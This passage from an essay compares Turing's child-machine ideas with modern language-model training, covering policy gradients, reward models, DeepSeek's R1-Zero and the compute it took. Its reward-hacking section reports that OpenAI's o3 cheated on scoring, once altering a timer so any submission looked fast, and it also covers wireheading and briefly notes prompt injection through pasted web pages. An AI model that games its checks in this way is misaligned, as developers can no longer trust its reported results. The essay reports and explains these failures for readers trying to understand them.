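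Turing had done all of this by hand, on paper. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes from the same report, he imagined a faster way. Once electronic computers were available, someone could program definite "teaching policies" into the computer along with the learner, let the system run for a good while, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to check its progress. This passage is read less often than the one about the notebook, but it describes much of today's reinforcement learning rather well.

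Later readers disagree about how closely the P-type resembled a reinforcement learner. *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) describes Turing's work on it as an investigation of reinforcement learning. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) compares his 1950 definition of reward with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and finds the two broadly similar. Rouly, in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, calls the similarities "only qualitative", partly because a P-type's situations do not represent states of the world.

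Rouly built P-type controllers and tested them in simulated mice. In one experiment, the mice lived in an enclosure with four feeding stations, only one of which worked at a time. They could smell the food, and a fall in hunger counted as pleasure. A control group of 255 mice that could smell but not learn all failed to survive. Most of the 255 mice with P-type controllers also failed to learn to survive, and the group averaged 2,870 movements in a lifetime. Three reached about 20,000 before Rouly stopped them because he ran out of time. He examined their tables and found that they had learnt to stay near the food and not explore, which was sensible given the reward he had set up but a poor way to learn about the enclosure.

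### The policy-gradient rule

A language model has no table to fill in. Its weights give every possible output some probability, and reinforcement learning has to shift those probabilities. Ronald Williams published the basic method for neural networks in 1992, and most reinforcement learning on language models uses some descendant of it, known as a policy gradient because researchers call the learner's way of choosing its policy. The program lets the model produce an output, obtains a reward, and changes each weight as follows:

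new weight = old weight + step size × (reward − baseline) × slope of ln p(output)

Here p(output) is the probability the model gave to the output it just produced, and the slope is how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight rises. The baseline is a typical reward. If the reward is above the baseline, each weight moves in the direction that makes the output more probable, and if it is below, each weight moves the other way.

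The rule follows from a short piece of algebra. The model's average reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of p(output) × reward(output). We want the slope of that sum. The slope of p equals p times the slope of ln p, so the slope of the average reward is

average of [reward × slope of ln p(output)]

taken over outputs that the model itself produces. Sampling some outputs therefore gives an estimate of which way to move. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average alone, because the probabilities always add up to one, but it makes the estimates less noisy. The slope of the reward itself never appears, so the program can use any source of rewards that returns a number, whether that is a person, a second network or a set of software tests.

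Suppose a single weight w replaces one blank in a P-type table, and the machine picks 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0, it is equally likely to pick 0 or 1. Say it picks 1 and receives a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The slope of ln p is 0.5, so w rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of picking 1 goes from 50 to about 56 per cent. In the P-type, one pleasure signal would have made the choice permanent. If the machine picks 0 and receives nothing, w also rises by 0.25, so the failure makes 1 more likely. Pain in the P-type would only have restored the random choice.

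A language model's output may run to thousands of tokens, and ln p is then a sum with one term per token. When the answer earns a good reward, the rule makes all of its tokens more probable, including those in a muddled paragraph that contributed nothing. Turing's pleasure signal had the same fault. The modern method works despite this because it averages over very many answers, and useful steps appear in rewarded answers more often than useless ones.

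### Reward models and the schoolmaster's anger

For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write a formula for the reward, so the scores come from a network trained on people's choices between answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this network a reward model. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single number. In the standard version, if it gives answers A and B the scores a and b, then

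probability that people prefer A = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

A reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The model can then score millions of new answers without anyone reading them.

People are often less directly involved than this suggests. For DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, an earlier model judged helpfulness. According to the company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, shuffling the order because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that the winning answers were about as long as the losing ones, so that the reward model would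 not learn to prefer longer answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

In his 1951 talk, Turing said he thought that as the machine's education went on, it would come to treat certain conditions as desirable because they had constantly gone together with pleasure. A schoolmaster's expressions of anger might become so ominous that he no longer needed to "apply the cane". Reward models also put a learnt signal in place of the teacher's own response, but Turing's machine learns to interpret the schoolmaster's behaviour, whereas a reward model learns to imitate the teacher's judgements. The language model doesn't read the reward model's scores; the training program uses them to change the language model's weights.

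The value model in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for this kind of training, is a closer match. It estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished answer will earn, much as Turing's pupil could tell from a face what was coming. DeepSeek left out the value model, which is usually about as large as the language model. DeepSeek's researchers also argue that an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the final reward, since the language model may later go back and correct itself.

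### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming allow a simpler reward because answers can be checked automatically. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or automatic checkers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. DeepSeek's first experiment of this kind, R1-Zero, is the closest modern equivalent of Turing's reward and punishment inputs.

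The researchers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples of good answers. At each training step they gave it 32 questions and had it write 16 responses to each, with its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. A math answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping to the format, but none for how it reasoned.

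The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The best training questions are therefore ones the model sometimes gets right. GRPO also limits how much the model gains from a large change in an answer's probability. It penalises drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which the researchers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

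Training ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model produced about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, its share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The share reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers had the model try each problem repeatedly and took its most common answer. The answers grew longer during training, and the model more often checked its own work or tried another approach, although no one had directly rewarded it for doing so.

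R1-Zero was an awkward product, however. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of reasoning, and its answers were hard to read. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers general requests, it won only 24.7 per cent of comparisons. The developers built the released model, R1, in four stages:

- They trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples in a readable, conversational style.
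- They applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and added a reward for staying in one language.
- They had the resulting model produce many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including ordinary requests.
- They ran a further 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and brought in reward models for helpfulness and safety only for the last 400.

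According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the rule-based stage comes first because it builds fragile reasoning skills safely, and preference rewards become feasible only once those skills are solid. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, but its 87.6 per cent on AlpacaEval was much higher than R1-Zero's score. Rewards for checkable answers had produced nearly all of R1's mathematical ability but very little of its ability to respond well to general instructions.

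Other researchers have since tried to extend the method to questions whose answers no simple rule can check. *Where and What to Reward?* describes two of these attempts. Ma and colleagues (2025) used a model to check answers to questions from many fields in their work on General-Reasoner. Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) trained models to think before answering ordinary chat requests, and scored the answers with a reward model. Their work combines R1-Zero's kind of reasoning with the older kind of reward, so it also has the weaknesses of a learnt reward model.

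### What the P-type and the language model have in common

| | P-type machine | Language model under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | random digit at each blank | random draw from the model's own probabilities |
| Effect of reward | makes all recent choices permanent | makes the whole answer somewhat more probable |
| Effect of punishment | erases recent choices | makes the whole answer somewhat less probable |
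| What changes | separate entries in a table | potentially every weight, slightly |
| Undoing a mistake | impossible after pleasure | possible with further training |
| Start | blank, with fair coin tosses | pretrained on trillions of tokens |
| Source of reward | Turing, by hand | a program or a second network |

The first three rows support Turing's view. Both learners produce behaviour partly at random, receive a judgement with no explanation, and strengthen whatever behaviour came before a good one. Turing also wanted to automate the teacher, and this is now done on a scale he could hardly have tried on paper.

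The weights that help a model with one algebra problem are also used in the next, so a reward on one can improve the other. In a P-type table, filling in situation 3 doesn't help the machine with situation 4. Neither Rouly's mice nor Turing had the benefit of shared weights, and Turing had to correct a thousand situations more or less separately.

The pretrained start probably matters most. Turing illustrated his preference for random trial with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 works. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st attempt, while drawing at random takes about 149 attempts on average. Random trial works well only when good answers are common among those the learner is likely to try.

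Pretraining makes correct answers common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. DeepSeek's base model already got 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems right, and if all the problems were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer about 93 per cent of the time. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a given three-token answer only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to strengthen. DeepSeek's researchers say that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. Some of the web pages also held answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore already learned much from other people's reasoning before the improvement that the researchers call "self-evolution". Turing,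 too, thought that reward and punishment could be at best a part of teaching, because a reward conveys so little information.

### Reward hacking

The policy-gradient rule needs only a numerical score, so it strengthens any behavior that raises the score. If an answer scores high without doing what the developers wanted, training makes similar answers more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the main way teaching by reward goes wrong.

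Learnt judges, or reward models, are the easiest to exploit. A reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike those. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. For this reason, DeepSeek's researchers did not use reward models for reasoning tasks. They also found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used those rewards only for the last 400 steps. They say that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an unsolved problem for tasks such as writing, where no reliable judge exists.

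A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but it still checks only part of what the developers care about. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a guess backed by worthless reasoning still earns full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. For competition programming, the developers had a model write test cases and kept those that correct programs passed and faulty ones failed. Even with this careful filtering, a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

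Later models have gone further and tampered with the scoring. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the gap might exist because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster, and it altered the timer so that any submission would look fast.

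METR tested o3 after its training, so these figures do not show how the habit arose. The most likely source is training that rewards passing automatic checks, because a trick that passes the checks earns the same reward as a real solution. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks, so 30 per cent is not a general rate of cheating. Still, o3 was among the most capable models of its time, and its ability to read and rewrite code helped make the cheating possible.

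Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", but he did not discuss the danger that behaviour might satisfy the criterion and still disappoint the teacher. His own experiment gave him little reason to, because he had written out the table he wanted before he rewarded anything and could compare each choice with it directly. The danger becomes serious only when the teacher wants behaviour that he cannot specify in advance, which is the case that makes teaching worthwhile.

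### A goal written by the designers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky proposed that programmers design the seed AI's goal system rather than instill its purposes through reward and punishment. The AI would ultimately aim at its supergoals, and would pursue anything else only because it predicted that it would lead to them. It would avoid a harmful action because it expected the action to work against its goals, without needing a memory of pain to deter it.

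Yudkowsky had a particular reason to distrust reward in a program that can rewrite itself. If the AI's goal is its pleasure signal, its easiest "improvement" is to turn that signal up to the maximum and leave it there. People call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. An AI whose goal concerned the outside world would have no reason to make this change, since it would do nothing for the world. Altering the timer is a similar failure, and the seed AI proposal anticipated this kind of problem better than Turing's did.

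Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI to treat its description of the goal as an uncertain hypothesis, and what the programmers told it as evidence about what they had meant. He did not expect them to write a complete definition of good behaviour, so the AI would still have to learn much of its goal. A badly specified goal would also be no safer than a badly specified reward, and a powerful system might pursue it more consistently.

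Developers use rewards largely because they can recognise good answers that they can't define. Engineers did write DeepSeek's reward rule for mathematics by hand, but even that rule is not a goal in Yudkowsky's sense, because it is part of the training program and not the released model. The model keeps only the changes that the rule made to its weights, which may or may not amount to caring about correct answers.

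## Teaching through language

Turing argued in 1950 that reward and punishment can be only part of teaching because they convey too little information. If a pupil has no other link to the teacher, he wrote, the amount of information the pupil receives roughly cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. With two possible signals, a lesson of n signals can take 2ⁿ forms, so it can single out at most one possibility in 2ⁿ, which is n bits of information. The limit is approximate because a teacher who can also stay silent has three options at each moment, worth up to 1.6 bits, and a reward with many grades can carry more. Even with these additions, the method would be too slow for dictating a book.

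### The price of "Casabianca"

Turing's example was a child learning to recite Hemans's *Casabianca*, a 40-line poem that generations of British schoolchildren knew by heart. He imagined that the child could discover the words only by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and supposed that the child would end up very sore. He didn't give the number of blows, but we can estimate it.

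The poem has 242 words, or about 1,240 characters with spaces. How much information it holds depends on how well a reader could have predicted it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was measuring the predictability of English text in 1950. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) had people guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, and told them after each guess whether it was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 on the first try. Shannon then imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could rebuild the passage from a list of how many guesses each character took, so the list holds as much information as the passage. Most of the entries are ones, so the list can be written in a short code.

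From many such guesses, Shannon calculated that each character of ordinary literary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or roughly one bit, once a reader knows the previous 100 characters. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry almost 4.8 bits.

| How the child finds the text | Questions | Blows |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal questions, at one bit per character | 1,240 | 620 |
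| Guessing letter by letter, as well as the person in Shannon's passage | 2,400 | 1,170 |
| Ideal questions from a child who knows the alphabet but no English | 5,900 | 2,950 |

An ideal question splits the remaining possibilities into two equally probable halves, so half the answers are "no". No child could think up 1,240 ideal questions. The second row, which uses the 96 wrong guesses that Shannon's guesser made in 102 characters, is more realistic. Shannon found that poetry is usually somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary prose, so the figures in all but the last row are probably too low. A teacher could read the poem aloud in about two minutes.

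The limit applies to what a teacher can tell a pupil, not to what the pupil can work out. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, although each game gave it only a single result. Its programmers had supplied the rules of chess, which already determine which moves are good, so the program only had to find them. A child could not work out the wording of "Casabianca" through practice in this way.

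### The unemotional channel

Turing's remedy was to give the machine "unemotional" channels of communication. He had used "unemotional" in 1948 to describe the sense lines of the P-type machine, which the teacher could set without causing pleasure or pain. In 1950 he proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then sending the orders through the unemotional channels. He expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

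Suppose the machine can perform 128 different acts, and the teacher wants a word for each. There are 128! ways to match words to acts, so teaching the right one takes at least log₂(128!), or about 716, yes-or-no signals. After that, each word the teacher says picks out one of the 128 acts and so conveys 7 bits without any reward. After about a hundred orders, the words have conveyed as much information as it took to teach them. If the words can also combine into sentences, this happens much sooner.

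Turing gave an example of how the version of the child machine with built-in logic would follow an order. The teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine records as an established fact that the teacher said this. It also holds as an established fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it infers the command itself, and so it starts its homework. Its obedience therefore depends on its belief about the teacher. Turing didn't explain how the machine would acquire that belief, though reward would be the obvious way to instil it.

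### Every token is a lesson

Pretraining also sends information through a channel without rewards, but it uses the channel differently. The training program measures how badly the network predicted a passage of N tokens by averaging its surprise:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × sum over the passage of log₂ p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability that the network, having seen all the earlier tokens, gave to the one that actually came next. If three tokens had probabilities of one half, one eighth and one quarter, the surprises are 1, 3 and 2 bits, and the cross-entropy is their average, 2 bits per token. This is the earlier penalty −ln p, averaged over the tokens and expressed in bits. Engineers usually keep the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.

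Cross-entropy cannot fall to zero, because text is never completely predictable. It equals the entropy of the text, which is the average surprise of a perfect predictor, plus an extra amount from errors in the network's probabilities, and training can remove only that extra amount.

Shannon's figures show what a predictor gains by using more of the preceding text. Someone who knows only how common each character is in English has 4.0 bits of uncertainty per character. Knowing the previous character reduces this to 3.3 bits, and knowing the previous two reduces it to 3.1. To get from there to about one bit, a predictor has to use words, idioms, grammar and the subject of the passage. Karpathy's microgpt, which has 27 tokens, the same number as Shannon's alphabet, starts at about 4.8 bits and gets down to 3.5. That is close to the 3.3 bits for English prose when the previous character is known,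 although microgpt is trained on names, which are a different kind of text.

A network learns far more from seeing the correct token than from being told whether its guess was right. If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, seeing that token supplies 6.6 bits. Being told "wrong" about a guess that had a one-in-ten chance of being right supplies about 0.15 bits, and the network still has to find the correct token some other way.

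### Text against reward, in bits

A worked solution to a mathematics problem might run to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, a network that trains on this text can receive about 4,000 bits, while a network that writes its own solution and gets a reward of 1 or 0 receives at most one bit.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment of 2025 produced about 5.3 million answers, each marked right or wrong. Leaving aside the small reward for format, the marks carried at most 5.3 million bits, about as much information as a million words of English by Shannon's estimate, or ten novels. The model's pretraining had used trillions of tokens. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Karpathy described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for minutes, and the training program then spreads the few bits of the verdict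 across everything it did.

However, bits measure how much information a channel can carry, and a learner may have little use for that information. Much of what is unpredictable in a web page is which surname or synonym comes next, while a reward concerns the model's own answer and what the developers want. R1-Zero improved greatly at contest mathematics while receiving no more information from its teacher than ten novels contain, because pretraining had already supplied most of the mathematics.

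A month before Karpathy's remark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the problem in *Richard Sutton*, his interview with the computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Patel asked whether a person starting a job could learn enough about the clients and the company from reward, which conveys so little. Sutton answered that an agent learns "from all the data". It acts, observes what follows, and builds a model of what its actions lead to, and the reward is a small but crucial part of that model. Sutton therefore agrees with Turing that reward alone conveys too little, but he supplements it with observation, whereas Turing used language.

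### Learning to obey

A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of language, but it does not follow orders reliably. Given the words "Do your homework now", a base model may well continue with a child's excuse, because that is what often comes next in a story. Instruction fine-tuning, on requests paired with good replies, changes this by reducing the surprise of the replies:

fine-tuning loss = −(1/R) × sum over the reply of log₂ p(token, given the request and the reply so far)

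R is the number of tokens in the reply. The program usually leaves the request out of the sum because the developers want the model to answer requests, not write them. Otherwise the method is the same as pretraining, applied to a small, carefully chosen collection.

A few thousand examples can have a large effect, because the model already knows the language in which the orders come. The first stage of R1's training used only a few thousand. Network size matters less here than one might expect. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the smaller model to follow instructions, first with examples and then with a reward model.

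Developers have therefore reversed Turing's order of teaching. He wanted to use rewards to teach the machine a language of command, then give the remaining lessons in that language. A language model first acquires language and most of its knowledge, then learns from examples to obey, and is trained with rewards last. Turing's forecast that obedience would reduce the need for rewards still holds. A user who wants every answer in French can ask for it in one sentence, and nobody has to reward the model for each French word.

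The unemotional channel in a language model also has a weakness that Turing's lacks. His machine could tell the teacher's words from everything else because it recorded who had said them. A language model receives its instructions and the text it reads as one stream of tokens, so if a user pastes in a web page that contains an order, the model may carry it out. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the right party, but this only partly works.

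### Turing on learning a language

In 1948 Turing listed learning languages among the things a brain with hardly any body might do. He thought it would be the most impressive of them because it is the most human, but it seemed to him to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". Games, mathematics and code-breaking needed less contact with the outside world. By 1950 he was willing to have someone try teaching language to a machine with good sense organs, and in his 1951 talk he imagined a pupil taught by typewriter, without any sense organs.

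The last version is the closest to a chatbot. But in all of them, a teacher addresses the pupil and chooses what it should hear. Turing never described a machine that learns by predicting a mass of text that nobody selected for it and that is mostly addressed to someone else. This is the largest difference between his scheme and current practice. Machines taught this way learn to use a language fluently without eyes or legs, so his doubt of 1948 has turned out to be wrong for them.

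Turing's computers gave him little reason to think of pretraining. In the five-bit code of a teleprinter, the poem "Casabianca" alone would have taken up nearly 4 per cent of the Manchester machine's store. Shannon's work was closer to pretraining than anything Turing wrote. He treated prediction of the next character as a measure of what someone knows about a language, and described how an ideal predictor, "a machine or person", would order its guesses. But he wanted to measure English, and did not suggest educating a machine this way. Seventy-four years later, Sutton told Patel that nobody had expected neural networks to be so effective with language.

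### Text in the early seed AI writings

Yudkowsky's early work gives reading a minor role. In his 2002 chapter, concepts are abstracted from what the sensory modalities supply, and thoughts are combinations of concepts. A machine without the lower levels could store sentences, but the words would not refer to anything. Neither that chapter nor *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* proposes getting most of the machine's ability from a huge collection of text.

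In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI treats its programmers' statements as evidence, so it can allow for a programmer being mistaken or phrasing a wish badly. Turing's machine believes that everything the teacher says is true, and it would have to give up that belief to allow for the teacher's mistakes. Modern fine-tuning makes replies like the examples more probable, but leaves open what the model believes about the people who wrote them.

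A language model takes in a large part of human culture during pretraining, and culture was Yudkowsky's example of weak self-improvement. By his classification, pretraining is therefore a kind of learning that he did not expect to be enough. It also happens before the system can work on its own design, which was what he cared about.

### Education, experience or evolution

People who build or criticise language models disagree about which of Turing's three components pretraining resembles: the initial state of the mind, its education or its other experience. In 2025 Sutton and Karpathy argued about this with explicit reference to Turing's child machine.

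Sutton answered that pretraining resembles none of them. He quoted Turing's wish for a machine that can learn from experience, and defined experience as "the things that actually happen in your life". A network in pretraining takes no actions and meets no consequences. It learns what some person did in some situation, with the implication that it should do the same. Sutton also argued that a language model has no goal, so nothing it says can be right or wrong, and that it makes no real prediction of how the world will respond. When Patel asked whether school was a kind of training data, Sutton replied that formal schooling is a bad foundation for a theory and the exception among animals, since squirrels, for example, learn about the world without it.

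Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to learning by trial and error. They differ over what needs explaining. Patel wants to know how people came to make semiconductors, and Sutton thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a person.

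Turing's views give Sutton doubtful support here. In the lecture with the line about experience, the machine also has a master to learn from, and Turing meant his child machine to have lessons. He did not require its "other experience" to consist of the results of its own acts.

Sutton's claim about prediction also seems too strong for pretraining, though it fairly describes a model after release. The next token in a dialogue is often part of the other person's reply, and in a laboratory report it may be part of the experiment's result. When the network predicts these tokens wrongly, the training program changes the weights in proportion to the error. Once developers freeze the weights, an unexpected reply no longer changes them.

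A week after the interview Patel offered a different reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL." By this he meant that predicting a token is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. The policy-gradient rule lets us check this. Let c be the correct token, and give the network a reward of 1 when it picks c and 0 otherwise. The average change to a weight is then proportional to

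p(c) × slope of ln p(c)

whereas pretraining uses the slope of ln p(c) alone. Both push the weight the same way, so Patel has a point. But if the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the push from reward is on average a hundred times weaker, because the network has to hit on the token by chance before it can earn anything. The text supplies the token at once. This is the "Casabianca" argument again, for a single word.

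Karpathy argues that pretraining stands in for evolution. In an October 2025 essay, reposted by MarketNews, he grants that Sutton's ideal is close to Turing's child machine, with "no giant pretraining stage of imitating internet webpages". He also accepts that animals get no supervised fine-tuning, since they may watch a demonstration but nobody directly forces their actions to match it. But he denies that animals start blank. DEV Community repeats his example of the baby zebra, which runs within minutes of its birth, whereas a network that started from random weights and learnt to move by reward would only twitch. Evolution prepared the zebra, and engineers, who cannot rerun evolution, use the internet instead, which is why he writes that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." On this view, the base model corresponds to the child machine, and everything done to it afterwards corresponds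 to the child's upbringing.

Later that month he qualified the comparison. In a passage that Willison quotes, he told Patel that developers are not training by evolution, and that imitating what people have put on the internet produces "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. So pretraining and evolution both provide a useful starting point, but the two processes are quite different.

Patel objected that evolution passes on much less than pretraining does. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that evolution fits its results into 3 gigabytes of DNA, which makes it look more like a search for a learning algorithm than a source of knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA is a remarkable compression and includes ways of learning, but said that he wants to build useful things and that imitation is the method people know how to use.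 That explains why developers pretrain, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection. The zebra example weakens the objection a little, since running is a skill and not merely a way to acquire one.

Turing's analogy with evolution counts against applying Karpathy's reading to the 1950 scheme. Turing compared hereditary material to the structure of the child machine, mutation to changes in that structure, and natural selection to the experimenter's judgement. In his plan, evolution therefore corresponds to researchers trying one design after another. That work produced the transformer, and training the transformer on text comes afterwards.

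"Education" describes pretraining better than Sutton allows, because people wrote textbooks and encyclopedias to teach. But no teacher checks what the network has understood before going on, and the training text also includes forum arguments and shopping pages. Turing's "other experience" best describes most of the text, though some of it is education. Karpathy's comparison is still useful for explaining why reinforcement learning works on a pretrained model and fails on a blank one.

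The size of pretrained weights also suggests that they are more like experience than inheritance. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 900 times as many bits as the human genome. Even compressed severalfold, they would hold far more information than any animal inherits, including the date of the Battle of the Nile and quite possibly the full text of the poem "Casabianca".

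## How much computing and experience the learner needs

Learning from trillions of words takes a great deal of memory and calculation. In 1950 Turing expected neither to be an obstacle. He called the problem "mainly one of programming", trusted engineers to build a large enough memory, and thought computers probably didn't need to run any faster.

### Turing's margin of safety

Turing thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed elsewhere.

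The comparison leaves out how many parts work at once. Billions of cells in a brain can be active together, whereas the Manchester computer carried out one instruction at a time, fewer than a thousand a second, and left nearly all of its store unused at any moment. An ordinary program can still run well this way because it looks up only the few entries it needs. Turing may well have imagined a store full of facts and rules working the same way. But a neural network typically uses almost all of its weights for every token. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so at a thousand multiplications a second it would need about 34 hours to produce one token, while Turing's test allows five minutes for all the questioning.

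Turing trained the P-type by hand because he had no computer to run it on. Proudfoot notes that simulating Turing's B-type machines, networks of simple units that he hoped to train, needed so much computing that nobody managed it in his lifetime. He seems to have regarded the shortage of computing as a temporary nuisance.

### Why the early child machines stayed small

The people who took up Turing's idea also had little computing power, but more would not have helped most of them much. Oettinger's shopping program of 1951 ran on EDSAC, the Cambridge computer, which had at most 1,024 storage locations of 17 bits, about a tenth of the capacity of the Manchester store. But once the program knew which shop sold what, it had nothing left to learn from its simulated town.

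In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a learner, MENACE, out of about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position in noughts and crosses and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. Michie drew a bead at random to choose MENACE's move. After a win he added beads of the colours drawn, and after a loss he took some away, so good moves became more likely. It learnt to play well. But changing the beads in one box had no effect on the others, just as filling in one line of a P-type table had no effect on the rest. The method could not have been extended to chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, too many to give each its own matchbox or place in storage.

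Michie's group at Edinburgh then built the Freddy robots, which learnt to handle objects and to fit differently shaped blocks together into a toy. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on AI for the British research council, and funding for such work largely ended. Freddy could also learn only as fast as its arm moved, a limit that more money could have eased but not removed. The same limit applied to Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks's group built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s and that people taught by playing with it. One robot can collect at most 24 hours of experience a day, however fast its computer is.

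Michie thought the difficulty lay in making a machine teachable rather than in computing. According to Proudfoot, he said in 2001 that programmers already knew how to get knowledge into a program and represent it there, but still had to build a machine with enough command of language to be taught and some rapport with its teacher.

### The training of one recent model

Few developers publish both the number of tokens and the number of operations used to train a model. A group of Swiss institutions led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL published both for a model with 70 billion weights that they released in September 2025. Their report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 15 trillion training tokens and an estimated 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

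Anyone can check the second figure against the first with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Apertus has 7 × 10¹⁰ weights and was trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the published estimate.

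The Manchester machine, at a thousand operations a second, would have needed about 200 trillion years for the training run, or 15,000 times the age of the universe. The Swiss group used around 6 million hours of graphics-processor time. They estimate that they could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 processors, using about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The weights, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 100,000 times the 10⁷ bits that Turing regarded as practicable.

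If each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses passes on one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundred billion times as many as the Manchester machine. Over twenty years that comes to about 6 × 10²², a hundredth of what training Apertus took. Nobody knows how many operations a signal should count as, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so a person's upbringing may take about as much calculation as training Apertus did. The difference in energy is much clearer. A brain runs on about 20 watts and uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, less than a thousandth of the energy used to train Apertus.

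### What a child hears

Turing assumed, as "a first approximation", that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Measured in words, this assumption is far off. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) puts a child's input at about 10 million words over the first two to five years, and about 100 million by age 12.

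A token averages about three quarters of an English word and less in many other languages, and Apertus's text covers more than 1,000 languages. Its 15 trillion tokens therefore come to something like 10 trillion words:

10¹³ words ÷ 10⁸ words = 100,000

A twelve-year-old has heard an average of about 23,000 words a day. At that rate, hearing all of Apertus's training text would take 1.2 million years. On the 90-day schedule, the processors get through as many words every second as a child hears in nearly two months. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a typical gap of three or four orders of magnitude between large language models and children, but for Apertus the gap is nearer to five.

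Some of Apertus's extra training text covers subjects no child learns, such as law and chemistry, and more languages than one person could learn. The ratio therefore overstates how much text a machine needs just to learn to talk.

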